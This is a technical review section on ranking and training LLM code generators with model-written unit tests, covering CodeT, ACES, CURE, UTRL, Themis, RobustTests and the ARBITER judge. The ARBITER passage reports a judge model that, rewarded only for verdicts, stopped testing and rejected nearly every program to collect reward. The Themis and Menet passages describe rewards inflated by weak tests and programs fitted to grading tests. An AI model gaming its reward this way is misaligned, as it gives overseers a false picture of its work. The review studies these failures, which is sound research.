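One HumanEval exercise is to check whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 30 programs wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold, yet passed 226 generated tests. The correct group passed only 218 but contained 61 programs, so CodeT, which combines group size with tests passed, ranked it higher. With the small Codex model, ranking groups only by tests passed picked a correct program for 29.9% of the exercises, worse than taking a single attempt. Ranking only by group size gave 41.2%, and combining the two gave 44.5%. With the strongest Codex model, CodeT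 raised the share from 47.0% to 65.8%.

CodeT fails when the wrong programs agree with each other. Another exercise asks for a list in ascending or descending order depending on "sum( first index value, last index value)". This means the first value plus the last, but the programs in the top-ranked group added up the whole list. For 53 of the 164 exercises, the small model wrote a correct program that CodeT did not place in the top group. Chen and colleagues attribute about 20% of these cases to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and untested corner cases, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the description.

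The CodeT paper also shows how much a little trusted evidence helps. Its experiment added one correct input-output example to each problem description in CodeContests, a set of hard contest problems. CodeT alone picked a correct program for 3.2% of the problems. Discarding the programs that failed the example and choosing at random from the rest gave 9.9%, and applying CodeT after this filter gave 9.6%. On much easier introductory problems, CodeT alone did better than the filter alone (47.3% against 43.6%). Generated tests were therefore most useful where the model could already write decent ones.

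### More tests, especially for hard problems

A simpler method is to choose the program that passes the most tests. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how the number of tests affects this method. For each problem in HumanEval Plus, a version of HumanEval with stricter official tests, one model wrote 200 programs and another wrote up to 100 tests, each with several inputs.

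More tests led to better choices for every combination of models. With GPT-4o writing the tests, the gain was 11 percentage points for programs by Llama 3 8B and 5 points for programs by the larger Llama 3 70B. Ma and colleagues also divided the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them, leaving out those it never solved, and found that the hardest group gained the most. But tests for hard problems can also take the most compute. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) still uses CodeT as a baseline, with up to 500 tests per problem on HumanEval+ but only 100 on LiveCodeBench, where the problems are longer.

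Ma and colleagues then trained a small model, CodeRM-8B, to write unit tests, using examples that a reference solution passed and wrong programs failed. They measured how often single tests and sets of 100 tests misjudged programs written by Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test writer | False accepts, one test | False accepts, 100 tests | False rejects, one test | False rejects, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
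| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7% | 20.4% | 46.1% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.1% | 17.2% | 34.5% | 26.0% |
| CodeRM-8B | 11.2% | 16.5% | 38.6% | 22.7% |

Combined tests rejected far fewer correct programs but accepted more incorrect ones. Individual tests from the 70B model were better than those from CodeRM-8B, but 100 combined tests from CodeRM-8B were better than 100 from the larger model. Ma and colleagues suggest that CodeRM-8B writes more varied tests, whose mistakes would be more likely to cancel out.

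### Discriminative power

Counting passes gives test 4 in the example as much influence as test 1. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, instead give each test a weight and rank programs by the total weight of the tests they pass. The right weight depends on the test's *discriminative power*, its pass rate among correct programs minus its pass rate among incorrect ones:

$$\delta_j = \alpha_j - \beta_j$$

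Here $\alpha_j$ is the share of correct programs that pass test $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the share of incorrect programs that pass it. All the correct programs and none of the incorrect ones pass tests 1 and 2, so each test has a discriminative power of 1. One of the two incorrect programs also passes test 3, which lowers its discriminative power to 0.5. Test 4 has a discriminative power of −1 because both incorrect programs pass it and none of the correct ones do.

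A test's discriminative power is different from its validity. A valid test that every program passes has a discriminative power of 0 and doesn't help rank programs, while an invalid test can still be useful. For example, if 60% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones happen to produce the order that the earlier test requires for customers of the same age, that test has a discriminative power of 0.5. As a strict filter it would reject 40% of the correct programs, but in a ranking it moves correct programs up on average.

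Invalid tests are useful only where correct programs may produce different outputs. If the specification allows only one output, every correct program fails a test that expects a different one, so $\alpha_j$ is 0 and the test can't help.

Sun and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance that at least one correct program is among the top $k$. With $n^-$ incorrect programs and weights $w_j$,

$$P(\text{success}) \ge 1 - \frac{n^-}{k}\, e^{-R/2}, \qquad R = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j \delta_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

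The proof compares one correct program with one incorrect program. Test $j$ adds $w_j$ to the correct program's lead if only that program passes, subtracts $w_j$ if only the incorrect one passes, and otherwise changes nothing. On average, test $j$ adds $w_j\delta_j$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the lead is zero or negative is at most $e^{-R/2}$. The factor $n^-/k$ accounts for the number of incorrect programs that could take the top places.

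If all $m$ tests have equal weight, $R$ is $m$ times the square of their average discriminative power. Doubling the number of tests then doubles $R$, as long as the average is positive and stays the same, which fits what Ma and colleagues found. The best non-negative weights are proportional to $\max(0, \delta_j)$, where $\delta_j$ is the discriminative power of test $j$, so misleading tests get no weight.

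Ideal weights can give a much stronger guarantee than equal weights. Suppose there are 100 wrong programs and 500 tests, half with a discriminative power of 0.4 and half with −0.2. Equal weights give $R = 500 \times 0.1^2 = 5$, and the bound for the top program is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The ideal weights give $R = 250 \times 0.4^2 = 40$, and success is practically certain. These figures rely on an independence assumption that real tests violate, but they show why the weights are worth estimating.

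### Scoring each test by the others

A test's discriminative power depends on which programs are correct, which is unknown. ACES avoids needing this information by setting one test aside, ranking the programs by the remaining tests, and checking whether programs that pass the held-out test rank above those that fail it. It measures this with the *leave-one-out AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen program that passes the held-out test ranks above a randomly chosen one that fails it, with ties counting as half.

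Without test 1, A, B and C pass two tests each and D passes one. A and B pass test 1, while C and D fail it. Pairing each program that passes with each that fails gives four pairs, with two ties (A and B against C) and two wins (A and B against D), so the AUC is 0.75. The same procedure gives 0.75 for test 2 and 0.83 for test 3. Test 4 gets 0 because the programs that pass it rank last by the other tests.

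To see how this relates to discriminative power, let $A$ be the probability that the remaining tests rank a random correct program above a random incorrect one. For a pair in which one program passes test $j$ and the other fails it, there are three possibilities:

- The passing program is correct and the failing one is not. The passing program then ranks higher with probability $A$.
- The passing program is incorrect and the failing one is correct. The probability is then $1 - A$.
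- Both are correct or both are incorrect. The probability is then 1/2.

If $q_{10}$ is the probability that only the passing program is correct and $q_{01}$ the probability that only the failing one is, the expected AUC exceeds 1/2 by $(q_{10} - q_{01})(A - \tfrac12)$. Let $\pi$ be the share of programs that are correct and $p_j$ the share that pass the test. By Bayes' rule, $q_{10}$ is $\alpha_j(1-\beta_j)$ and $q_{01}$ is $\beta_j(1-\alpha_j)$, each multiplied by the same factor, $\pi(1-\pi)$ divided by $p_j(1-p_j)$. In the difference, the products of $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ cancel, which leaves the factor times $\alpha_j - \beta_j$, the discriminative power. The result is

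$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{AUC}_j] - \tfrac12 = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{p_j(1-p_j)}\left(A - \tfrac12\right)\delta_j.$$

The share of correct programs is the same for every test, and with hundreds of tests $A$ barely changes when one of them is missing. Anyone can read the pass rate $p_j$ from the table. Multiplying by $p_j(1-p_j)$ therefore leaves a quantity roughly proportional to discriminative power, and the simpler version of the method, ACES-C, uses it as the weight:

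$$w_j = \max\left(0,\ \mathrm{AUC}_j - \tfrac12\right) p_j (1-p_j)$$

In the example, tests 1, 2 and 3 each get a weight of 0.0625 and test 4 gets 0. Programs A and B score 0.1875, C scores 0.0625 and D scores 0. Test 3 gets as much weight as test 1, although it discriminates half as well, because with only four tests $A$ varies with which test is left out. $A$ is 0.75 without test 1 and 1 without test 3.

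All of this depends on the sign of $A - \tfrac12$. If the remaining tests rank wrong programs above correct ones, the sign flips, and ACES-C rewards the misleading tests and drops the good ones. Sun and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the average discriminative power is above $2\sqrt{\ln 2/m}$, about 0.07 for 500 tests. The four-test example falls below its threshold of 0.83, so the theory doesn't guarantee the correct result in that example.

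A second version, ACES-O, doesn't formally need this assumption. It starts with equal weights and repeatedly adjusts them, giving more weight to tests that agree with the current ranking. Each adjustment changes the ranking, so a good test that looked misleading under the first ranking can regain weight.

### What the weights gain

In the main experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the top-ranked program was correct. MBPP is a set of basic Python problems.

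| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no ranking | 68.4 | 58.8 | 66.8 |
| CodeT | 78.1 | 67.9 | 71.9 |
| Counting passes | 80.5 | 69.5 | 68.6 |
| ACES-C | 82.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| ACES-O | 84.2 | 74.4 | 72.4 |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt on the two HumanEval sets comes from having tests at all. On HumanEval, ACES-O beats counting passes by six of 164 problems. Sun and colleagues used slightly different settings for ACES-O on each benchmark. They report that results varied by at most about two points over a wide range of settings, but that is a good part of the gain over counting passes.

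ACES-C helped more on harder problems from LeetCode. With programs and tests by DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a single attempt solved 20.7% of the problems. Choosing the program that passed the most tests lowered this to 17.1%, while ACES-C raised it to 25.0%. ACES-O reached only 19.7%. It also did worse than ACES-C with the two other models on this benchmark, although it did better in the main experiments. Without trusted answers, a developer can't be sure which version will work better on a new set of problems.

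Removing the tests with an AUC of 1/2 or less and counting the rest equally gained at most 0.7 points over counting all tests equally. Over 70% of ACES-C's gain came from the sizes of the weights. The removal step also missed many misleading tests. These made up 18.8% of all tests on HumanEval and 26.3% on MBPP, and about half of them on HumanEval and two thirds on MBPP still got a positive weight (9.5% and 17.3% of all tests). Most of the tests it missed had a discriminative power close to zero and did little damage to a ranking, but they could still spoil an all-or-nothing reward.

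Sun and colleagues used the official labels to check how often their assumption held. Among problems with both correct and incorrect programs, it held for 83% on HumanEval and 71% on MBPP. On MBPP, all methods did almost perfectly when the average discriminative power was high. In the middle range, ACES-O chose correctly for 52 of 89 problems, compared with 35 for counting passes. Among the 14 problems with the worst tests, no method got more than one right. A user of ACES doesn't have the official labels, so they can't tell which of these groups a given problem belongs to.

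Any ranking also puts some program first, so ACES still picks one when all 200 programs are wrong, and its score does not show that the program is unfit to use.

### Four copies of one mistake

Suppose the model misread the description the same way several times and wrote four versions of test 4, perhaps with different inputs. There are now seven tests, and their average discriminative power falls from 0.375 to −0.21.

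| Program | Tests passed | CodeT, plain product | CodeT with square root | ACES-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 3 | 6 | 4.24 | 0 |
| B (correct) | 3 | 6 | 4.24 | 0 |
| C (wrong) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| D (wrong) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |

When ACES sets one copy aside, the other three still raise C and D in the ranking, so each copy gets an AUC of 0.75. Tests 1 and 2 get 0, and test 3 gets 0.17. All the weight goes to the wrong tests, and the two wrong programs share first place. ACES-O starts from the same equal weights, so it would probably give the copies even more weight. CodeT's plain product still picks A and B because they form a larger group, but the square root that Chen and colleagues prefer changes the choice to C.

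No formula can solve this in general from the pass/fail table alone, because the same table could come from a task where C and D are correct and the four matching tests are the good ones. Agreement can expose a mistake that a few samples make, but when most samples share a mistake, the correct ones look like outliers. Drawing more samples from the same model doesn't help, because about the same proportion will contain the mistake. CANDOR's panel has the same weakness.

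ACES excludes this situation by assuming that, given whether a program is correct, its results on different tests are independent. Tests that repeat the same misreading violate this assumption completely, and even good tests violate it to some extent, because a single bug can make a program fail many of them. Sun and colleagues leave correlated tests to future work. Their main experiments also used an old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if careless slips disappear faster than misreadings of vague descriptions, a larger proportion of the remaining mistakes will be common to many tests.

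### Filtering tests without a reference solution

The same kind of agreement can also filter a test suite. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) describes ConVerTest, which writes tests from a description alone, for software that doesn't exist yet. A model drafts test scenarios without expected results, then completes each one several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common completion. Separately, the model writes candidate programs and revises them after asking itself questions about possible faults. ConVerTest then applies CodeT's score to the programs and tests, picks a program from the top group and discards every test that this program fails.

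The gain was largest for Gemma, the weakest of the three models. On BigCodeBench-Hard, whose tasks draw on many Python libraries, 35% of the tests Gemma wrote in one step were valid. Drafting the scenarios first raised this to 45%, and choosing the most common completion raised it to 51%. After the cross-check against candidate programs, 90% of the remaining tests were valid. The cross-check kept 90% of the valid tests, and the mutation score fell only from 74% to 72%.

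These figures imply that the cross-check removed about nine in ten of Gemma's invalid tests. It did much worse with GPT-5-mini on another benchmark, Less Basic Python Problems. ConVerTest kept 96% of the valid tests there and raised their share from 77% to 84%, which implies that it removed only about four in ten invalid ones. One possible explanation is that a stronger model makes fewer random mistakes, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes appear in both its tests and its programs.

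The causes of invalid tests also suggest that some errors are easier to filter than others. Two annotators examined 100 invalid tests. In 28%, the test expected behaviour that the description never asked for, such as sorting a list in place when the task was to return a sorted list. Another 19% called a library function wrongly, and 12% stemmed from an ambiguous or incomplete description. A test with a wrong library call should fail when run on a correct program, but an ambiguous description can lead to the same error in both the program and the test.

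If the program picked for the cross-check has a bug, ConVerTest discards the valid tests that would have revealed it and keeps any that require the buggy behavior. When Taherkhani and colleagues skipped the step in which the model questions and revises its programs, the share of valid tests kept for a Qwen model on BigCodeBench-Hard fell from 91% to 85%, and the mutation score fell from 67% to 61%.

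### Ambiguity that testing can't resolve

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) compare ways of choosing a program and study how much a model can improve its programs by revising them with its own tests. They looked at 261,566 tests that a large Qwen3 model wrote for three benchmarks. On average, a test failed 37% of the generated programs, but most tests either passed nearly all of them or failed nearly all of them.

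Menet and colleagues describe the tests in the high-failure cluster as stringent, such as edge-case checks. Some probably are, but a test with a wrong expected value also fails most programs. Suppose 10% of the programs for a task are correct. A perfect test fails the other 90%. A test based on a misreading shared by 10% of the programs also fails 90%, and every program it passes is wrong. The two tests have the same failure rate, but discriminative power is 1 for the perfect test and negative for the other.

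Their comparison also bears on all-or-nothing rewards. They used ten generated test suites to rank programs, either by the number of suites each program passed completely or by the share of individual tests it passed. With GPT-OSS-120B on quantum programming tasks, choosing at random was correct 42.0% of the time, ranking by complete suites 48.5%, and ranking by individual tests 54.1%. One invalid test makes a whole suite's result unreliable but barely changes a program's share of passes. Menet and colleagues also prove that, when grouping programs, measuring how similarly two programs behave is less noisy than checking, as CodeT does, whether they behave identically.

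For revision, they treat the model as if it chose each new attempt according to its current estimate of which solution is best. This is an idealization, as they acknowledge. In this model, the average loss per attempt over $T$ attempts, compared with always submitting the best solution, is at most

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma_T}{T}} + \Delta.$$

The first term covers what the model can learn by running code, such as how a library behaves. $\Gamma_T$ measures the uncertainty about this, $\beta$ is a constant, and the term shrinks with more attempts. $\Delta$ is the loss that remains even when the model has the result of every test it could run, because the description doesn't fully specify what the program should do.

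In each of ten rounds, the Qwen3 model wrote tests and a program and then saw the results. For comparison, it also worked with feedback from the official tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Own tests, first round | Own tests, tenth round | Official tests, tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 33.4 | 33.1 | 63.8 |
| Quantum programming | 53.0 | 56.2 | 72.3 |
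| LeetCode | 24.7 | 72.1 | 72.1 |

The LeetCode problem descriptions usually include example inputs and outputs, and on these problems the model's own tests were as useful as the official ones. The other two benchmarks lack such examples, and on one of them, BigCodeBench-Hard, ten rounds of self-testing did not improve the results.

Menet and colleagues estimate $\Delta$ as the difference between the last two columns. This difference probably overstates the ambiguity, because with official feedback the model could fit its program to the tests that graded it. The difference also depends on how well a model writes tests. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 hardly improved with their own tests on any of the three benchmarks, even though the descriptions were the same.

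Adding examples to the quantum programming descriptions raised the gain from self-testing from 3.2 to 7.1 points. Gemini 3 Pro wrote these examples from the official tests, so they revealed part of the answer. Agreement between the self-testing model's programs and its tests could not have provided that information.

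## Training on generated tests for contest problems: CURE and its successors

The examples that helped Menet and colleagues' model came from official tests, and competitive programming has plenty of trusted evidence of this kind. A contest problem states the exact format and limits of its input, and usually allows only one correct output for each input. Contest sites also keep old submissions with their verdicts, so researchers can run generated tests on programs known to be right or wrong and count how many of each pass. Except where official tests are mentioned, language models wrote the tests in this section or wrote programs that produce them.

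### Grading tests with old submissions

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, collected 1,840 problems from three contest sites, with an average of 37 wrong submissions per problem. They grade a test suite by its *detection rate*, the share of wrong submissions that fail at least one test, and its *verifier accuracy*, the share of problems for which the suite catches every known wrong submission. Neither metric measures false rejects, because the researchers first discard tests that disagree with a correct solution.

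When models wrote complete tests from the problem description, few tests passed this check. The remaining suites often had a detection rate below 60%, and verifier accuracy was below 10%. Generation works better when the model supplies only the inputs and a correct solution computes the outputs. On 270 recent problems, 50 random inputs per problem gave a detection rate of 81.1% and a verifier accuracy of 16.7%.

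Adding more random inputs helps less and less, because many of them catch the same faults. Suppose that one test catches a given wrong program with probability $p$, and that the results of different tests have an average correlation of $\rho$. Then $n$ tests are worth about $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. However large $n$ gets, this never exceeds $1/\rho$, so the detection rate levels off near

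$$1-(1-p)^{1/\rho}.$$

With invented values of $p = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the tests can catch at most 88% of wrong programs, whereas 100 independent tests would catch nearly all of them.

SAGA, the researchers' own method, is designed to produce more varied test inputs. It gives a model ten correct human solutions to each problem, along with wrong submissions paired with the same user's later correct one, and the model writes scripts that generate inputs aimed at the differences. With 50 tests per problem, SAGA reached a detection rate of 90.6% and a verifier accuracy of 32.6%.

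The gap between those two numbers matters for training. These problems had 41 wrong submissions each on average, so if misses were spread evenly, a suite would catch every wrong submission on only about 2% of problems. The misses must be concentrated in certain problems, but two thirds of the problems still have at least one known wrong program that passes. A model in training makes many attempts at each problem, so it may well write one.

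### CURE: one model, two jobs

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, which trains a single model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. Every program runs on every generated test and on the problem's official tests. A program's reward is the number of official tests it passes, and it counts as correct if it passes them all.

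The reward for a test comes from asking when it helps to pick the program with the most passes. Let $p_u$ be the probability that a generated test is valid, $p_{01}$ the probability that a wrong program passes a valid test, and $p_{00}$ the probability that a wrong program passes an invalid one. Wang and colleagues assume that a correct program passes every valid test and fails every invalid one. As in the proof for ACES, what matters is how much each test adds, on average, to a correct program's lead over a wrong one. A valid test that the wrong program fails adds one pass, and an invalid test that the wrong program passes takes one away, so the average is

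$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

If $\mu$ is positive and the $m$ tests are independent, the correct program scores higher with probability at least $1 - e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$. Under these assumptions, $\mu$ is the average discriminative power of the tests.

The official tests let CURE estimate $\mu$ for a single test. Let $W$ be the number of wrong programs and $b_k$ the number of them that pass test $k$. Let $v_k$ be 1 if every correct program passes the test, and 0 otherwise. After multiplying by $W$, which is the same for every test of a problem, the reward is

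$$R_k = v_k W - b_k.$$

A test that accepts all the correct programs gains one point for each wrong program it rejects. Any other test loses one point for each wrong program it accepts. In the earlier example with four programs, tests 1 and 2 would each score 2, test 3 would score 1, and test 4, which has a wrong expected value, would score −2.

A reward simpler than CURE's, which gives 1 to any test that all the correct programs pass, encourages trivial tests. Wrong programs passed 42.2% of valid tests under the simpler reward and 36.5% under CURE's. They passed 14.7% and 9.1% of invalid tests, respectively.

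### The labels that CURE still needs

CURE needs no ground-truth code, as Wang and colleagues say, but it does need ground-truth tests. Each of its 4,500 training problems, taken from CodeContests, comes with official tests. These determine every program's reward and which programs count as correct when CURE scores the generated tests. The generated tests do not affect the programs' rewards. Coding and test writing develop together because one model does both and because CURE uses the programs to score the tests.

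Mistakes in the official tests therefore distort the rewards for generated tests. Suppose the official tests miss the fault in program C from the earlier example, so C counts as correct. Tests 1 and 2, which catch the fault, now fail a supposedly correct program, and their reward falls from 2 to 0. Test 3, which misses the fault, still earns 1 and now has the highest reward. CURE would discourage the tests that catch faults the official tests miss. The invalid tests that *AetherCode* found in CodeContests would also make some correct programs count as wrong.

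CURE still improved the models substantially. The table shows percentages for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after training. In the last column, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the program that passes the most tests is chosen as the answer.

| Benchmark | Correct tests | Correct programs, one attempt | Correct programs, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 27.8 → 73.3 | 36.4 → 47.5 | 51.7 → 60.2 |
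| MBPP | 72.8 → 91.6 | 76.3 → 78.5 | 83.2 → 88.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7 → 81.4 | 33.5 → 40.5 | 45.1 → 50.5 |
| CodeContests | 43.8 → 86.0 | 25.6 → 32.1 | 33.4 → 44.4 |
| Codeforces | 20.7 → 82.3 | 7.3 → 12.1 | 12.5 → 25.9 |

The tests improved far more than the choice of programs did, perhaps partly because the prompt tells the model to pick an input it can handle reliably and to choose another if it is unsure of the output. This is a sensible way to avoid wrong expected values, but it may also steer the model away from inputs that expose subtle faults.

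The tests also helped select programs written by other models. GPT-4o-mini solved 50.7% of LiveCodeBench problems when it chose among 16 of its own programs using its own tests, and 56.8% when it used tests from a 4-billion-parameter model trained with CURE.

Wang and colleagues then used tests from the same small model as the only reward for training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. After 150 steps, its gains were comparable to those from training on official tests. This is the most direct evidence in this section that generated tests can replace official ones as a reward, although the small model had been trained using official tests on the same sort of problem.

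### UTRL: telling a model's program from the reference

By contrast, UTRL, introduced in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025), uses no official tests in training but needs a reference solution for each of its 15,249 problems. It trains two copies of Qwen3-4B, one to write test suites and one to write programs.

The test writer produces a suite of tests, and UTRL keeps only the valid ones, meaning those that the reference solution passes. One part of the reward is the share of the programmer model's programs that fail at least one valid test. If three of five tests are valid and four of six programs fail at least one of them, this part is 4/6. The other part is the number of valid tests divided by the number of tests written, or by a set minimum if the suite is smaller. Without the minimum, a suite with one trivial valid test would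 get the full score for validity.

The programmer model's reward is the share of valid tests that its program passes. The programmer and the test writer take turns training. After the programmer's first turn, the share of its programs that the tests caught fell from 0.626 to 0.375, and further training of the test writer raised it to 0.447. A third round brought little improvement.

CURE penalizes a test if any correct program fails it, whereas UTRL checks the test only against the reference solution. If a problem allows several outputs and the test accepts only the reference's, UTRL rewards the test writer for rejecting correct programs that print a different valid output. This should be uncommon in contests, where most problems have a single right output, but it would be a serious flaw in ordinary software.

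Lee and colleagues used the finished tests to choose among 32 programs by Qwen3-8B for each of 945 problems.

| Tests used to choose | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with UTRL | 14.9% |
| Official tests | 20.3% |

UTRL's tests achieved a little over half the gain possible with official tests. Lee and colleagues also applied UTRL to the 7-billion-parameter model that CURE used, with the same number of CodeContests problems. The resulting tests led to a correct choice on 14.1% of problems, compared with 9.7% for CURE's. One difference that could partly explain this is that UTRL trains the model to write a suite of tests that complement each other, while CURE scores each test separately.

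The programmer model solved 15.3% of problems in one attempt, nearly as many as the same model trained on official tests (15.9%). When trained on tests written by GPT-4o, it solved less than 12%.

### Rewards that rise too quickly

Ye, Liu and colleagues studied what happens when the tests are too weak in *Themis*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 10,000 problems from KodCode, a dataset in which language models wrote the problems, tests and reference solutions. The tests accepted many wrong programs, so the average reward soon approached 1 and GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from. The signal also vanishes when an invalid test fails every attempt, but then the low reward is a possible sign of a problem. Here the high reward made training look successful, while the average score on three benchmarks fell slightly, from 57.2% to 56.7%.

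Weak tests also let through what Ye and colleagues call "slow positives", programs that give the right answer but take too long. If an input can contain 100,000 numbers, a program that compares every pair takes about five billion steps, and a contest judge would reject it. But both this program and a fast one would pass a test with ten numbers, so training rewards them equally. The experiments don't separate the harm done by slow programs from the harm done by wrong ones.

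Their system, Themis, has a model write one program that generates inputs, including large ones, and another that checks whether an input obeys the problem's limits. A reference solution then computes the outputs. To save computing time in training, Themis keeps about 20 tests per problem, chosen mainly because they catch faulty programs written by models of different sizes.

With DeepSeek-R1 as the test writer, the reduced suites caught 94.7% of faulty programs, compared with 89.3% for the contest-site tests in the TACO dataset. The faulty programs were produced in the same way as those used to choose the tests, which favours Themis. TACO was also a fairly weak baseline, as about 40% of its problems had five tests or fewer.

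Training gives a fairer comparison. On LiveCodeBench, four Qwen models scored 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points higher after training with Themis's tests than with TACO's. On a filtered set of KodCode problems, replacing the original tests raised the average benchmark score from 57.7% to 58.8%. These small differences suggest that generated tests can match the published ones, but they are weak evidence that generated tests are better.

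### An input with no right answer

Running a reference solution always yields an expected output, even for an input the problem forbids. Zhang, Yan and colleagues give an example from their RobustTests method in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (August 2026).

The problem describes a network of points joined by edges, with exactly one route between any two points. For each point, the input gives the sum of its distances to all the others, and the program must find the length of every edge. Each length must be a positive whole number, and according to the problem statement, such lengths always exist.

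One generated test has eight points in a row, with the sums 32, 28, 22, 16, 16, 22, 28 and 32. Moving from the first point to the second brings seven points closer by the length of the edge between them and leaves one point farther away by the same amount, so the sum should fall by six times that length. It falls by 4, so the edge would have to be 2/3 long, which the problem rules out. The reference solution printed 0, presumably because its division drops fractions, and 0 became part of the expected output. Correct programs that handle the impossible division differently fail this test, including some written by Qwen3-32B. The input had passed an automatic check that covered only the format, the network's shape and the size of the numbers, not whether valid lengths existed.

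RobustTests starts with faulty programs that pass some but not all of a problem's existing tests. A model receives several of these programs and writes tests that the reference solution should pass and at least one of the faulty programs should fail. The method then groups tests that catch the same faulty programs and draws from each group, which leaves about 40 varied tests per problem.

The checking programs rejected about 30% of the raw tests. The researchers inspected the accepted tests by hand and found that about 10% were still invalid. Unless the invalid tests cluster in a few problems, nearly every suite of 40 contains at least one. Some may be harmless because correct programs happen to print the same meaningless output as the reference.

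### Partial credit

Zhang and colleagues use a graded reward to limit the damage from the remaining invalid tests. A program gets 1.1 if it passes every test, −0.1 if it passes none, and otherwise 0.1 times the fraction of tests it passes.

Suppose one of 40 tests is invalid. Two of eight attempts are correct and pass the other 39 tests, while six are wrong and pass only 20. An all-or-nothing reward gives all eight attempts 0. The graded reward gives the correct attempts 0.0975 and the wrong ones 0.05. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this small difference produces advantages of about +1.7 and −0.6, the same as if the invalid test weren't there.

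However, a wrong program can earn the same graded reward as a correct one, because it also passes 39 of 40 tests if it passes the invalid test and fails one valid test. When every attempt is wrong, the reward still reinforces whichever passes the most tests. The small factor of one tenth doesn't prevent this, because GRPO scales the differences back up unless some attempt in the group passes every test or none. That may be why changing the factor from 0.05 to 0.20 made little difference.

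The researchers trained Qwen3-32B with both kinds of reward and tested it on LiveCodeBench.

| Tests used in training | All-or-nothing reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests from CodeContests+ | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| RobustTests without the checking programs | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| RobustTests | 67.8% | 68.4% |

As expected, the graded reward helped more when more of the tests were invalid (1.2 points against 0.6). Removing invalid tests with the checking programs helped more than the graded reward did, adding 1.8 points under the all-or-nothing reward.

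### A judge that has to break the program

A judge agent can assess a program directly, but a verdict alone gives no evidence that it is correct. In *Beyond the Verdict* (October 2026), Deng, Li and colleagues trained a judge called ARBITER to support its rejections with evidence. The judge is given the problem and one program, and it can write and run code. It returns a verdict and a short diagnosis. If it rejects the program for anything but a compile error, it must also supply a script that generates an input on which the program fails.

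A separate system then checks whether the input is legal, runs both the program and a reference solution on it, and compares the results. The judge never has to supply the expected output, which removes the most common source of error in generated tests.

When a program is wrong, the judge earns 0.75 of the reward for an input that breaks it and only 0.05 for rejecting it. The rest is for a legal input (0.10), a script that runs (0.05), and naming the right type of failure (0.05). When Deng and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, the judge largely stopped testing, and its tool calls fell from about five per program to less than one. Because 85% of the programs in the training data were wrong, it could earn a high reward by rejecting nearly everything. Its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58% even as its reward rose.

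The method is still weak on correct programs, because no single input can prove a program correct. The judge gets the full reward for accepting a program that passed the official tests, even if the judge never tested it. It gets a bonus if it finds a real failure that those tests missed.

Training raised the share of wrong programs that the judge could break from 40.6% to 62.7% across two benchmarks. On 900 programs for 39 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. Two thirds of those programs are wrong, so rejecting every program would be 67% accurate. GPT-5.5 broke 81.5% of the wrong programs without special training or tools, but at about 65 times the estimated cost per program.

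The value of requiring a failing input is clearest on the harder Olympiad problems. Judging by its verdicts alone, ARBITER rejected about a third of the correct programs and accepted roughly 7% of the wrong ones. Counting only a confirmed failing input as a rejection would eliminate almost all false rejections, but it would let through about 21% of the wrong programs. It would let through 49% in a set of submissions whose faults the standard tests had missed.

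The judge sometimes found a failing input without giving a correct diagnosis. Three competitive programmers reviewed 400 of the diagnoses. The judge had found an input that made the program fail in 71.6% of the cases where the diagnosis was correct, and in 10.3% of the cases where the diagnosis was wrong or empty.

The verdicts are also useful for choosing among programs. Given 64 programs per LiveCodeBench problem, ARBITER chose a correct one 82.6% of the time, compared with 66.2% for random choice and 86.3% for perfect choice. CodeT's published result is 70.5%, but it used a different set of programs and a different amount of compute.

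### Without a reference solution

These methods all rely on trusted evidence, but some need it only during training.

| Method | Trusted evidence in training or construction | Needed for each new problem |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA | reference solutions, human submissions | the same |
| Themis | reference solutions | the same |
| RobustTests | reference solutions, existing tests | the same |
| CURE | official tests | description only |
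| UTRL | reference solutions | description only |
| ARBITER | official tests, reference solutions, input checkers | description and program; a reference solution to confirm wrong answers |

The results for SAGA, Themis and RobustTests would not carry over to tasks without reference solutions, because the tests' expected outputs come from running those solutions. Models trained with CURE or UTRL can write tests for a new problem from its description. Their results so far come from self-contained problems with precise statements, and 18% of the tests that CURE's larger model wrote for Codeforces problems were still wrong. These results do not show how well the models would write tests for a vague request to change a large program.

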